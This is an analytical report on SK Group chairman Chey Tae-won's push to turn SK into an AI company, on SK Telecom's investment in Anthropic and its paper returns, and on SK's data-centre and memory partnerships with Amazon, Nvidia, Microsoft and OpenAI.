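# Chey Tae-won and SK Group's AI strategy, including SK Telecom's investment in Anthropic

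## Who is Chey Tae-won, and why does he say SK must become an AI company?

SK Group is South Korea's second-largest conglomerate and a chaebol, or family-led business group. Its companies make memory chips, run the country's largest mobile network, refine oil, and sell gas, batteries and medicines. Chey Tae-won has led the group for nearly three decades (Jung, 2026, *SK chief pitches new capitalism in rare TV turn*). In November 2026 he told the heads of SK's companies that every company should redefine itself as an AI company, whatever it sells now.

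### The group and its chairman

SK controls hundreds of companies, which KED Global's *AI-driven shifts will unlock opportunities* (2024) sorts into four sectors: chips and materials; energy and chemicals; information and communications technology; and a mixed group of logistics, services and biotechnology. SK hynix matters most to the AI industry. It makes memory chips and, at the time of that article, led the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. To narrow the gap, chipmakers build HBM by stacking memory chips, linking the layers with thousands of tiny vertical connections and placing the stack right beside the processor.

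SK Telecom runs the mobile network, builds data centres and holds shares in Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude. An AI data centre is a building full of servers for training AI models and running them for customers. Engineers measure its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power because the power supply limits how many processors it can hold. This need for power makes SK's energy companies relevant to AI. SK Innovation refines oil and makes batteries, and SK Gas sells liquefied petroleum gas. When SK merged SK Innovation with its gas and power company SK E&S in 2024, supplying electricity to AI data centres was part of the plan, according to Asiae's *This Year, Choi Tae-won Met AI Big Shots 7 Times* (2024) ("Choi" is another spelling of Chey).

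Each of these companies has its own board and managers, and the listed ones also have outside shareholders, so the group chairman cannot simply issue an order to all of them. Chey exercises influence through the offices he holds. According to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Chey Tae-Won*, he has been chairman and chief executive of SK Inc., the holding company, since 2016. He also became chairman of SK Innovation in 2011, SK hynix in 2012 and SK Telecom in 2022. The heads of SK's companies coordinate group strategy through the SUPEX Council, which has an AI committee and is led by the chairman's cousin, Chey Chang-won. He attended the November 2026 seminar for chief executives that 고 (2026) reported in *최태원 SK 회장 "AI 반도체에서 서비스까지···성장 선순환 만들자*.

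Since 2021 Chey has also chaired the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which represents Korean business to the government. In that role he has made some of his best-known remarks on AI and asked for policies, such as more data centres and chips, that would often bring SK customers.

### His reasons, from 2024 to 2026

At the CES electronics show in January 2024, Chey called AI the beginning of a new era and said nobody could predict how far or how fast its effects would spread. Over the following months he met the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

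In August, Chey told staff at the Icheon Forum, a yearly gathering of SK employees and outside experts: "Leverage AI. That is how we can survive this new ecosystem." He said that the businesses making money at that point were those in the AI supply chain, and that the big technology companies were still spending heavily. He also said that data centres might need nuclear power one day, and that any change in how they get their electricity would open a market for SK. He expected "bumpy roads", KED Global reported, but said the industry would sustain itself once it had found the right business model.

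At the SK AI Summit in Seoul in November 2024, reporters asked Chey about portfolio rebalancing, SK's name for selling, merging or shrinking weaker businesses to cut debt and free up money. Chey replied that rebalancing and AI investment were "not completely different actions", because the group had to invest its savings elsewhere, and AI's share would grow. Asiae's *Choi Tae-won* (2024) also reports that he described cost as the main bottleneck in AI. He said SK's data centre technology would save its customers money, and added, "It is necessary to prove how much can be saved."

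At a group strategy meeting in 2025, Chey made a broader version of his survival argument. "The sustainable survival of companies depends on how they adapt to AI," he said, according to Mangalorean's *SK Group chairman calls for AI-led growth amid industrial revolution*. He wanted SK to use AI in electricity, energy and biotechnology as well as in information technology, whereas in 2024 he had mostly talked about selling to the AI industry.

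In his New Year message for 2026, Chey told employees that decades of work in memory chips, telecoms, energy and batteries had been "a journey that prepared us for today's AI era", in the translation by DigitalToday. At the Icheon Forum in June 2026, he said that SK had memory, data centres, energy and electrical equipment within one group, but that this "once-in-a-generation opportunity could slip away" unless every business moved at full speed. More than 90 percent of employees already used AI, he said, but their individual use had yet to improve the performance of whole teams. Nam (2026), in *SK chairman calls for full-fledged AI transformation*, adds that the executives present compared the task to the switch from steam engines to electricity, when factories had to redesign their work around the new source of power.

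### The AI flywheel and the token economy

Chey gave the strategy its present shape, a flywheel, at the CEO seminar of 12–14 November 2026, also in Icheon. A flywheel in this sense is a business cycle that feeds itself. 고 (2026), in *아마존 성장 공식 SK에 접목?*, likened Chey's version to Amazon's, in which low prices attract shoppers, shoppers attract sellers, and the extra volume pays for lower prices.

*SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services* (Ko, 2026) describes a cycle that links SK's businesses. SK's strength in AI chips supports building more "AI factories", a newer name for AI data centres. These provide the computing that AI services run on, and they need more electricity, which SK's energy companies can sell. Competitive energy prices and wider use of AI services then make it worthwhile to invest in more AI factories, which need additional advanced chips.

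Some of these links are stronger than others. The link from data centres to electricity is nearly certain, since a 900 MW site running at full load all year would use about 7.9 terawatt-hours (0.9 GW times 8,760 hours). The link from data centres to services is weaker. A new building creates room for AI services but no customers for them, and without paying customers nobody has a reason to build the next one. SK could also capture only part of the gain from the industry's growth, because an SK data centre can attract users who run other companies' models, and a boom in AI services can fill data centres that buy their memory from Samsung. Tying the businesses together also adds risk, because a fall in demand for AI services would hurt SK's data centres, power sales and chips at roughly the same time.

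The token economy is Chey's name for a market in which people trade AI computing and AI services as resources. It has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens their models read and write. The flywheel could, in principle, run on chips, buildings and power alone, but in the token economy SK would sell metered AI work as well. Yoo Young-sang, who heads the SUPEX Council's AI committee, had made the same argument about the whole country in July, saying that Korea should go beyond exporting chips and become an exporter of tokens, as reported by 정 (2026) in *유영상 SK AI위원장 "韓 반도체 넘어 '토큰' 수출국 돼야 AI 3강 가능해*.

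Chey also wants AI to become much cheaper, which is in some tension with this. A seller of tokens benefits from falling prices only if use grows faster than prices fall, which may well happen but isn't certain.

### Which of the reasons rest on evidence

Chey runs his arguments together in his speeches, and they deserve separate treatment, because the support for them differs a good deal.

The argument from SK's existing businesses is the best supported, at least for memory. SK hynix sells a product that AI processors need, and it already led the market in HBM before Chey built a strategy on it. The argument is only partly supported for energy. Data centres certainly need power, but whether SK will supply it depends on prices, permits and competitors. The argument for biotechnology and construction, which the New Year message also included, is mostly hope. The idea that SK spent decades preparing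 for AI is hindsight, since Chey became chairman of SK hynix ten years before ChatGPT appeared. That history explains why SK was well placed in 2024, but it doesn't show that the group's next investments will pay off.

Chey's argument that SK needs AI to survive is weaker than it sounds. In 2024 he pointed to the profits of companies that supply the AI industry. Those profits are a reason to become a supplier, but they don't show that a gas trader or a refiner will fail if it uses little AI. Ko does report that AI has helped some SK companies: SK Innovation has raised yields at its Ulsan complex with a "process map" that links equipment and operating data, SK hynix combines AI with digital twins (virtual copies of a factory) to make production more efficient, and SK Gas makes decisions faster after using AI to analyse its markets. These claims all come from SK, without figures, and they describe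 companies that run somewhat better with AI, which doesn't show that they would have failed without it.

Both arguments depend on a forecast of demand. Asiae's account of the strategy in 2024 cited the research firm MarketsandMarkets, which expected the world AI market to grow from $150.2 billion in 2023 to $1,345.2 billion in 2030, or 36.8 percent a year. At 20 percent a year, the market would reach only about $540 billion, two fifths of the forecast, and a group that had built for the higher figure would have a lot of idle equipment.

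Policy could also change demand. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safeguards could catch up. Two Korea University professors interviewed for *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'…韓 "영향 제한적, 기회·장벽 공존* (안, 최 and 서, 2026) disagreed about how a slowdown would affect Korean chipmakers. Lee Seong-yeop thought weaker competition could reduce orders for data centres and so for HBM. Choi Byung-ho expected the opposite, because safety research also needs large amounts of computing. Neither had data to settle the question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of slowdown.

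Chey makes the argument from national competitiveness mainly as head of the chamber. In April 2026, at an event hosted by a ruling-party lawmaker, he said that Korea should invest boldly in AI infrastructure, as it once did to become strong in telecoms and information technology. *최태원 “AI 인프라 없이 AI 강국 없다”…30GW 데이터센터 구축 촉구* (류, 2026) gives his target as 30 GW of data centres, more than thirty times the nearly 900 MW he gives for SK's data centre project at Ulsan. *최태원 "AI 혁명에 새 경제 해법 필요···한국, 지능 수출국 돼야* (강, 2026) reports that in November he told an audience at Seoul National University that Korea should export intelligence.

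The telecoms precedent is evidence that building first has worked for Korea before, but it makes building AI data centres early look less risky than it is. Cables stay useful for decades, while owners of AI processors replace them after a few years, so building too early costs more. SK also has a commercial interest, because 30 GW of data centres would need vast amounts of the memory and electricity it sells. Chey may still be right about the national interest, but the estimate would be more convincing from somebody with less to gain.

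### An AI agent for every citizen

Chey also makes a social case for AI. At a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, with President Lee Jae-myung in the audience, he set the goal that every Korean should have at least one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. According to Asiae's *Chey Tae-won*, he argued that Korea would then become a testbed where companies from anywhere could try out new AI products. Two months later, at the Ulsan Forum, he described a version for the city's residents called "AI for everyone". The agent would tell people which public benefits they could claim and handle requests about local government, transport, medicine and education. Millions of such agents would also use a great many tokens, so the social aim would support the flywheel.

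This view rests on a broader idea that Chey calls a capitalism of new value. He argues that economic growth does not by itself solve problems such as unemployment or pollution, so society should measure what companies and individuals do to solve them and pay in proportion. He presented the idea in October 2026 in a five-part lecture series on the public broadcaster EBS. AI would be used to find where tangled problems such as ageing, care and climate change begin and which part to tackle first. But at a festival on social value in September, he said that solving problems on the ground also takes human empathy, and he called for "people-centred AI".

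SK has tried the payment scheme for ten years. In the speech covered by 권 (2026), in *최태원 대한상의 회장 "AI로 사회적 비용 낮춰야…사회문제 풀면 보상 따라야*, Chey said that more than 470 companies, most of them social enterprises, had produced social benefits that SK valued at 540 billion won, and that sales at the companies it rewarded had grown by about 35 percent. Companies that received the incentive achieved at least three times the social results, according to a preview of the lectures by 권 (2026), *최태원 SK 회장, EBS 강연 출격..."20대로 돌아간다면?*. These figures are better evidence than anecdotes, but SK both paid the money and measured the benefit, and companies that join such a scheme may differ from the rest to begin with.

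Chey is more radical on education than on most subjects. He said on EBS that schools should become places to experiment, and he wants students to build things with AI and solve real problems for companies. He thinks AI raises a person's intelligence, but that this intelligence is not yet wisdom, because solving a problem usually means getting people to act. At the Tokyo Forum on 21 November, he called for universities with an entirely new design, suited to an "AI-native" society that accepts AI as part of its environment. The month before, SK had started AIGEN, a small experimental two-year programme of team projects that doesn't lead to a degree. Nam (2026), in *SK chair urges Korea-Japan joint AI talent development program*, quotes him asking for "new governance" in Tokyo, which in that speech meant the way people run universities and other institutions, not rules for AI.

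### The risks he names

The danger Chey describes most clearly is financial. At the Ulsan Forum on 11 September 2026, he warned that a bubble could form if the money flowing into AI does not earn enough. "AI needs to generate profits," he said, and must eventually pay for its own further investment. He had attached the same condition to his optimism in August 2024, and it concerns the weakest part of the flywheel, the paying customer. Two months after the warning, he asked his companies to commit themselves further. The push into services can be read as his answer to the bubble, since if the industry lacks revenue from users, SK should try to earn it. But the push also raises SK's exposure if he is right about the bubble.

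In the same speech he spoke of "speed, scale and safety", but accounts differ on what he was describing. The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026) describes the three as pillars of SK's own AI strategy. *최태원 SK그룹 회장 "울산, 제조AI·'모두의 AI' 잇는 AI시티로* (권, 2026), a Korean account, describes them as trends in AI generally, to which Chey added two new tasks, a business model and sustainability. Neither account explains "safety". It could mean the behaviour of AI models, data security or the prevention of factory accidents, a natural subject in an industrial city like Ulsan. The preview of his EBS lectures also repeats the three words without explaining them, then gives his main point, that useful services matter most.

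He has been more specific about jobs. In San Francisco he said that "we must create more jobs than those eliminated by AI", without saying how. On EBS in October he warned that too fast a change could bring mass layoffs, and that companies and society need time to adapt through repeated experiments. *최태원이 사흘간 던진 질문…한국은 누구와, 청년은 어떻게 일할까* (박, 2026) also reports a more hopeful prediction that higher productivity could let people choose their own companies and projects instead of working fixed hours for one employer. His call for time is in tension with what he had told SK's managers in June, that the danger was moving too slowly. Perhaps a company has to hurry because its rivals do, even where society would be better off with a slower pace, though Chey has not said this himself.

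Chey's remarks on regulation are mixed. In San Francisco he called for "strong AI governance" and for protecting the environment, but the report of the speech mentions no particular rule or regulator. Three weeks earlier, as head of the chamber, he had asked the speaker of parliament for better conditions for investment in advanced industries and said that institutions must keep up with companies, according to 전 (2026), in *조정식 만난 최태원 “AI 속도전...제도도 기업 속도 따라와야*.

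Chey has said very little in public about catastrophic risk, though he may have firm views on it. In his speeches in Ulsan, San Francisco and Tokyo and his lectures on EBS, as journalists reported them, he did not discuss the deliberate misuse of powerful AI, the loss of human control over it, or alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He mentioned safety in Ulsan, but he gave that speech the day before Amodei proposed a slowdown, so he was not responding to the proposal. 안 and colleagues quote other people on the proposal, but not Chey.

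## What did SK Telecom get for its investment in Anthropic?

SK has owned part of Anthropic, Amodei's company, since 2023. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is based in San Francisco. It does safety research and develops and sells the Claude family of large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

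SK Telecom has made a lot of money on paper from its Anthropic shares. As far as outsiders can tell, it has made much less from the product the two companies planned to build together.

### The 2023 deal

SK Telecom invested in Anthropic twice in 2023. In May, its Silicon Valley venture capital arm joined a $450 million funding round, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Anthropic raises $100 million from South Korea's SK Telecom*. The announcements do not give the venture arm's share. In August, SK Telecom itself invested another $100 million (about 130 billion won at the time) and signed a partnership agreement.

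Under the agreement, Anthropic would fine-tune a version of Claude for telecoms companies, which means training the existing model further on examples from that field so that it does better there. SK Telecom's experts would give feedback on Claude's answers, and Anthropic would use the feedback to train the model, according to Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023). The model was meant for customer service, marketing, sales and consumer apps, in Korean, English, Japanese, Spanish and other languages. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, would oversee the work.

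SK Telecom wanted other operators to use the joint model too, starting with its partners in the Global Telco AI Alliance, which it had launched a month earlier. SK Telecom's *SKT, 美 앤트로픽에 1억 달러 투자* (2023) described the investment as more than a financial one. It called the company Anthropic's "official premier partner" and said it would offer Korean businesses both Claude and the joint model at competitive prices.

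The two chief executives gave different reasons for the deal. Amodei said industry-specific models had "high potential to create safer and more reliable deployments of AI technology". In SK Telecom's *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic*, Ryu Young-sang, then its chief executive, spoke of synergy and of gaining "leadership in the AI ecosystem". Ryu, whose name is also spelled Yoo, now heads the SUPEX Council's AI committee.

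SK Telecom did cite safety elsewhere in its case for the deal. It praised Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and revise its own answers against a written set of principles. Baek, in *SK Telecom invests $100. mil in US AI startup Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that Anthropic had "a strong safety record". Neither of SK Telecom's releases quotes Chey, so these were the company's reasons and not necessarily his.

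### What became of the telecoms model

The model reached SK Telecom's call centres, but by then Claude was only one of the models it was built on. In April 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Launch Telco LLM in June*, SK Telecom was training several general models on telecoms data: its own A.X, OpenAI's GPT and Claude. The data covered terms such as 5G plans and handset subsidies, and the company's internal guidelines. People then rated the models' answers, and SK Telecom used the ratings in further training.

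A trial in the customer centre began in mid-October 2024. SK Telecom described a search tool that let call-centre staff ask questions in ordinary language, and a second tool that sorted the documents customers sent in. A third, due that December, would write up each call afterwards. The company planned to extend the search tool to all its customer service in 2025.

By March 2025 SK Telecom was using the Claude version in its customer centre. Eric Davis, who led the company's work with outside AI developers, presented results at an Anthropic event in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Innovates Customer Support with Telco LLM Based on Generative AI 'Claude'*. Staff rated the AI's help during calls 34 percent higher than the earlier service's. The share of low-quality answers fell by 68 percent, and the AI's write-ups after calls were about 89 percent as good as those by human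 staff.

According to Anthropic's *SK Telecom enhances customer support for millions of Koreans with Claude*, the 68 percent figure compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, which makes it the best evidence that the fine-tuning worked. The higher staff ratings are harder to credit to Claude alone, because SK Telecom had also connected the model to its own retrieval system, which finds relevant documents and passes them to the model before it answers. All the figures come from the two companies, which did not say how many calls or staff they were based on. The write-ups were still worse than human ones, and staff kept checking them. They may well save time, but neither company said how much.

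Davis also said that "brand safety" was SK Telecom's first reason for choosing Claude over other models, because "anything that tarnishes the brand is just a no-go". This kind of safety concerns embarrassing answers to customers, so it is narrower than the kind behind Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it still gave a careful developer a commercial advantage.

Davis promised a deeper version of the model in more languages, but there seem to be no published results after March 2025. When SK Telecom and Anthropic described the model in use, the only user they named was SK Telecom. They did not mention any use of the Claude version by Deutsche Telekom or Singtel, two of SK Telecom's partners in the alliance.

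Other Korean companies have become prominent sellers and users of Claude. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO* that LG CNS, the technology services company of the rival LG group, began using Claude itself in June 2026 and now supplies it to LG affiliates and outside clients. In October it became the first Korean company with preferred status in Anthropic's partner programme. Samsung SDS, its counterpart at Samsung, is bringing Claude to about 70,000 employees. In 2023, SK Telecom had hoped to win customers like these. It may still sell Claude, but Lee's survey of the Korean companies that gain from Anthropic discusses SK Telecom's shares without mentioning any sales of Claude.

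### What the shares are worth

SK Telecom's $100 million reportedly bought about 2 percent of Anthropic in 2023, which implies a valuation of about $5 billion. By June 2026 its share had fallen to about 0.3 percent, according to DigitalToday, because Anthropic had kept issuing new shares to raise money. But the stake was worth about $2.9 billion, based on the $965 billion valuation in Anthropic's Series H funding round in May 2026.

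SK Telecom also took part in that round. It bought 157,189 shares in the first half of 2026, which brought its holding to 3,860,330 at the end of June. *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'* (성, 2026) gives the cost as about 133.9 billion won, while *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법* (전, 2026) gives 139.9 billion.

The higher figure fits the accounts better. The stake's value in SK Telecom's accounts rose from 1.3762 trillion won at the end of 2025 to 3.505 trillion won at the end of June. According to 전, the increase of 2.1288 trillion won included 139.9 billion won of purchases and 1.9889 trillion won of revaluation. Together these make up the whole increase, so SK Telecom does not appear to have sold any shares in those six months. For earlier years, the only evidence is the company's explanation that new funding rounds had diluted its stake, which doesn't mention a sale but doesn't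 rule one out.

In September, Anthropic split each share into ten, which left SK Telecom with about 38.6 million shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, so the stake was worth about $3.75 billion. SK Telecom had paid about $204 million in total, according to 성 (2026), in *[특징주] SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*. The 2026 purchase cost about $90 million at the June 2026 exchange rate of roughly 1,500 won to the dollar, so SK Telecom had invested about $114 million before that.

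| Shares | Number after the split | Estimated cost | Value at $97.17 | Value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before 2026 | 37.0 million | $114 million | $3.60 billion | about 32 |
| Bought in the first half of 2026 | 1.6 million | $90 million | $153 million | about 1.7 |
| Total | 38.6 million | $204 million | $3.75 billion | about 18 |

About 98 percent of the gain therefore comes from the early shares. The later shares returned 70 percent within a year, which is excellent by ordinary standards but far less than the early shares earned. In won, the return was closer to 50 percent because the won rose against the dollar between June and November. The eighteenfold return in the bottom row averages these two very different investments, and a company that buys Anthropic shares now can't expect a return anything like that on the early shares.

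SK Telecom's holding may have risen to about 40 million shares because of anti-dilution terms, which can entitle early investors to extra ordinary shares when they convert their original ones. According to 전, that estimate comes from a press report and SK Telecom has not confirmed it. The extra shares would be worth a little over $130 million at the first day's closing price.

### Why it is still a paper gain

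SK Telecom still owns the shares, so its gain is unrealized. If it sells them, the amount it keeps will depend on the share price at the time and any tax.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, and on the first day of trading they rose as high as $115.10 before closing at $97.17, according to *앤트로픽 상장에 투자자도 '잭팟'···SKT 지분 5조원, 아마존·구글은 479조원* (유, 2026). *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that they closed at $88.30 the next day, 20 November. SK Telecom's stake was therefore worth about $4.4 billion at the peak and $3.4 billion at the second day's close. That drop of roughly $1 billion is about five times the total SK Telecom paid for its shares.

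SK Telecom probably can't sell its Anthropic shares yet. Existing shareholders may not sell during a lock-up period after a listing, and Lee Seung-woong, an analyst at Yuanta Securities, expects SK Telecom's to end in mid-May 2027. The exact terms, including any conditions for early release, are confidential. Other early shareholders also have large numbers of locked-up shares, so SK Telecom may have to sell alongside many of them. MarketWatch warned that the extra supply could push down the share price over the following year.

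SK Telecom has already been short of cash while holding valuable Anthropic shares. In February 2026 it announced that it would pay no year-end dividend, after a large data breach helped cut its 2025 operating profit by 41 percent, to 1.07 trillion won. Its accounts valued the Anthropic shares at more than that amount. The company declined to comment on whether the stake could help pay dividends, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Operating Profit Plunges 41% Last Year Due to Hacking Fallout*.

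Investors had bought SK Telecom shares in anticipation of Anthropic's listing. The price nearly doubled between the start of January and late August, from 53,000 won to 103,700. It had already lost part of that gain by November, and it fell more than 8 percent, to 73,200 won, on the morning after Anthropic's debut. Anyone who bought SK Telecom in August as a cheap way to invest in Anthropic had lost money, even though the listing succeeded.

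### Will SK Telecom sell?

SK Telecom's statements about selling its stake became firmer during 2026. In June its current chief executive, Jung Jae-heon, said that the company had no financial difficulties, wanted to keep working with Anthropic and had no immediate plan to sell. 안 (2026), in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*, also quotes him as saying that cooperation mattered more than profit from a listing. In late October, according to the headline of 정 (2026), in *[앤스로픽, 상장] SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커*, the company ruled out a sale because the main purpose was cooperation.

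A week later, on 4 November, finance chief Park Jong-seok told analysts that SK Telecom would decide whether to sell by weighing its business ties with Anthropic, market conditions and the money it needed for growth. Any proceeds might go to long-term investments such as AI data centres, depending on the company's finances and what would add most to shareholder value, according to 안 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] SKT "AIDC 2029년 가동 목표⋯5G SA는 12월 상용화*.

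Reporters interpreted this differently. On 16 November 전 reported, citing someone in the telecoms industry, that SK Telecom was not considering a sale at the time. Four days later Lee wrote that the company was weighing one. Both may be fair readings, since Park described how the company would decide but did not announce a decision. During the lock-up, SK Telecom also gives up nothing by saying that it won't sell.

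SK Telecom seems quite likely to sell some of its Anthropic shares after May 2027. It wants to build data centres and at least maintain its dividend, and both require cash. It could sell half its shares and remain a shareholder and business partner. Jung argues that holding shares supports cooperation, which is a reason to keep some of them but hardly requires keeping all 38.6 million.

### Security, memory and Anthropic's own chips

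The value of the stake doesn't include everything SK has gained from the relationship. SK Telecom is the only Asian mobile operator in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security cooperation programme, as 안 reported in June. Membership gave it early access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software at the level of a human expert. SK Telecom has an obvious use for such a model, because about 650,000 subscribers left after the 2025 data breach. Jung said that the two companies had recently made good progress on security, without giving details. It is unclear whether SK Telecom needed to own shares to join the project.

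SK hynix invested in Anthropic separately, joining the Series H round in May 2026 along with Samsung Electronics and the American memory maker Micron. Anthropic named all three as strategic infrastructure partners. The amounts are not public, but Lee reports that the two Korean chipmakers are thought to hold investments worth billions of dollars each. If so, SK hynix probably put far more into Anthropic in one round than SK Telecom did in three years, and at a much higher price.

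The investment strengthens SK hynix's ties with a company whose growth creates demand for memory. It also concentrates risk, as Chey's flywheel does, because if Anthropic's growth disappoints, SK hynix could lose orders and see its shares fall in value at the same time.

In July 2026 Chey disclosed that Anthropic had asked SK hynix to help supply chips for Anthropic's own AI processors. Chang (2026) reports in *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says* that he said this at the San Francisco summit, and 高 adds in *Anthropic也要自研AI芯片了！已向SK海力士寻求供应* that Amodei was on stage with him. An AI developer that designs its own processor can rely less on outside chip suppliers such as Nvidia, but it still has to buy HBM. SK hynix could therefore sell to Anthropic directly as well as to the companies that make processors for it. However, a request for supplies does not guarantee an order,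 and Chey was speaking as the prospective seller.

At the same summit, SK Telecom and Anthropic signed a memorandum on a gigawatt-scale data centre in Korea, according to *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026). In mid-November, 전 could not confirm that the memorandum had led to a contract with a fixed capacity and term.

### How much influence the shares carry

SK Telecom's shares give it almost no say in how Anthropic develops or sells AI. Before the listing, the holders of voting preferred shares, the class outside investors typically buy, together elected only one of seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The listing gave outside shareholders little more say. Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Its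 seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

SK Telecom owns less than 0.5 percent of Anthropic. Even if its shares carried ordinary votes, they would give it at most a quarter of one percent of the total, because the founders hold all but 49.9 percent of the votes. Amazon and Google together own nearly a hundred times as much, and they can't outvote the founders either. If Chey wanted Anthropic to slow down, speed up or build in Korea, he would have to persuade Amodei.

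Jung said SK Telecom had the chance to invest again in 2026 because it had been an early investor. But the size of a stake seems to matter little for day-to-day business. LG CNS also invested in 2023, through LG's venture arm and probably much less, but it now has the more visible role in bringing Claude to Korean companies.

SK has more bargaining power as a supplier of memory. *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 ‘HBM 공급 제약’ 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명* (전, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron might not be able to supply enough advanced memory in time. Anthropic therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its suppliers. But that bargaining power belongs to SK hynix rather than SK Telecom, and it will shrink if memory becomes plentiful or if Samsung and Micron can meet more of Anthropic's needs.

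## Which other AI firms does SK work with, and why does it also build its own models?

SK sells to, buys from or hopes to build data centres for several American AI companies, including Anthropic. SK Telecom also trains its own large language models, called A.X, so it competes with some of these partners.

Most of the agreements commit neither side to much. A letter of intent or a memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records only what the two sides hope to do, whereas a contract sets out what each must supply, at what price and by when.

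| Partner | What SK would provide | What SK would receive | Form | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | A data centre in Ulsan | A large cloud company as partner | Joint project | Under construction |
| Nvidia | Memory, and orders for processors | Processors, memory sales, joint chip design | Letter of intent, July 2026 | First phase planned for 2027 |
| Microsoft | Memory for AI servers | Long-term sales | Plan for a supply deal, July 2026 | No terms published |
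| OpenAI | Memory and data centres | A large customer | MOU, October 2025 | Still in talks |

SK hynix's regular memory sales are much more certain than anything in this table, and they would continue even if all of these plans fell through.

### Amazon and the Ulsan data centre

SK Telecom is building the Ulsan data centre with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. The centre will cost about 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) and should open in the second half of 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*.

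SK has given three figures for the size of the Ulsan data center. The companies launched it as a 100 MW facility, and in July 2026 SK Telecom set a target of 1 GW. On 11 September, Chey told reporters that "Ulsan has almost come all the way to 900 megawatts". He was talking about the planned expansion, which he hoped to announce soon, and he said talks with big technology companies were going quickly. The 900 MW figure therefore seems to describe capacity under negotiation. The Korea Herald's *SK Group chief visits AI data center under construction in Ulsan* (2026) reported that the site was still being built when Chey visited on 10 September.

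Much depends on those talks because SK Telecom clearly can't build a gigawatt from its own profits, even if later phases are cheaper and customers pay for their own processors. If the 7 trillion won pays for the first 100 MW, a gigawatt at the same rate would cost about 70 trillion won. SK Telecom's entire Anthropic stake, worth roughly 5 trillion won after the listing, would pay for about 70 MW.

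Amazon agreed in San Francisco in July to expand its cooperation with SK beyond the first Ulsan project. Newsway, a Korean news site, pointed out in November that it is important to watch whether construction starts on such projects. Construction has started in Ulsan, so Amazon is ahead of SK's other partners by that measure.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI

SK and Nvidia announced a "long-term" partnership in June 2026 to develop chips for AI accelerators and expand data centres and chip factories, according to *SK, Nvidia form ‘long-term’ partnership for chip design, AI infrastructure* (Nam, 2026).

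In July, SK and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for more than $500 billion of cooperation. SK Telecom would build a 2 GW AI factory with Nvidia's next generation of processors, and its systems would use HBM4, SK hynix's newest high-bandwidth memory. The site would open in phases from 2027, 박 reported from the summit. Telecompaper's headline, *SK commits to USD 500bn+ AI infrastructure partnership with Nvidia*, is too strong, because the article describes the collaboration as planned.

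The $500 billion is hard to interpret because money would flow in both directions. SK Telecom would pay Nvidia for processors, and Nvidia would pay SK hynix for the memory in them, so some of SK Telecom's spending would return to the group. The companies gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether SK would earn more than it spent. It is also unclear whether Nvidia's 2 GW overlaps with the more than 2 GW that SK Telecom plans for the two Gyeongsang provinces around Ulsan. If it does, adding up SK's announcements would count some capacity twice.

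SK is pursuing a long-term deal to supply Microsoft with memory for AI servers and wants the two companies to develop new memory products together. Microsoft is also planning another data centre in Busan, apparently without SK. Microsoft could become an excellent customer for SK hynix without benefiting SK Telecom.

OpenAI's agreement is the oldest of the three and shows how an MOU can be delayed. In October 2025 Samsung and SK signed up to Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Eleven months later Kim Kyoung-hoon, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, said that the Korean part was taking longer than expected. The technology had moved so fast that the data centre the companies imagined in 2025 was no longer quite what they needed. Chey discussed infrastructure and memory with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in July, but the companies were still in talks in November.

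Kim's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, building too early is riskier. But a company that waits for its customers to settle on a design may lose them to a competitor that has space ready.

### The alliance of telecoms companies

SK Telecom's earlier plan was to work with other telecoms companies. In July 2023 it formed the Global Telco AI Alliance with Deutsche Telekom, Singtel of Singapore and e& of the United Arab Emirates. The members wanted to pool their knowledge in a language model for the industry, and in 2024 they and SoftBank of Japan announced a joint company to develop it. Together they had far more customers than SK Telecom could reach in Korea.

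The alliance had no visible part in the models and agreements that SK Telecom announced in July 2026. It is unclear whether the members formally gave up the joint company. The case for a shared model may have weakened because general models improved quickly and an operator could adapt Claude or GPT for its call centre by itself, as SK Telecom did.

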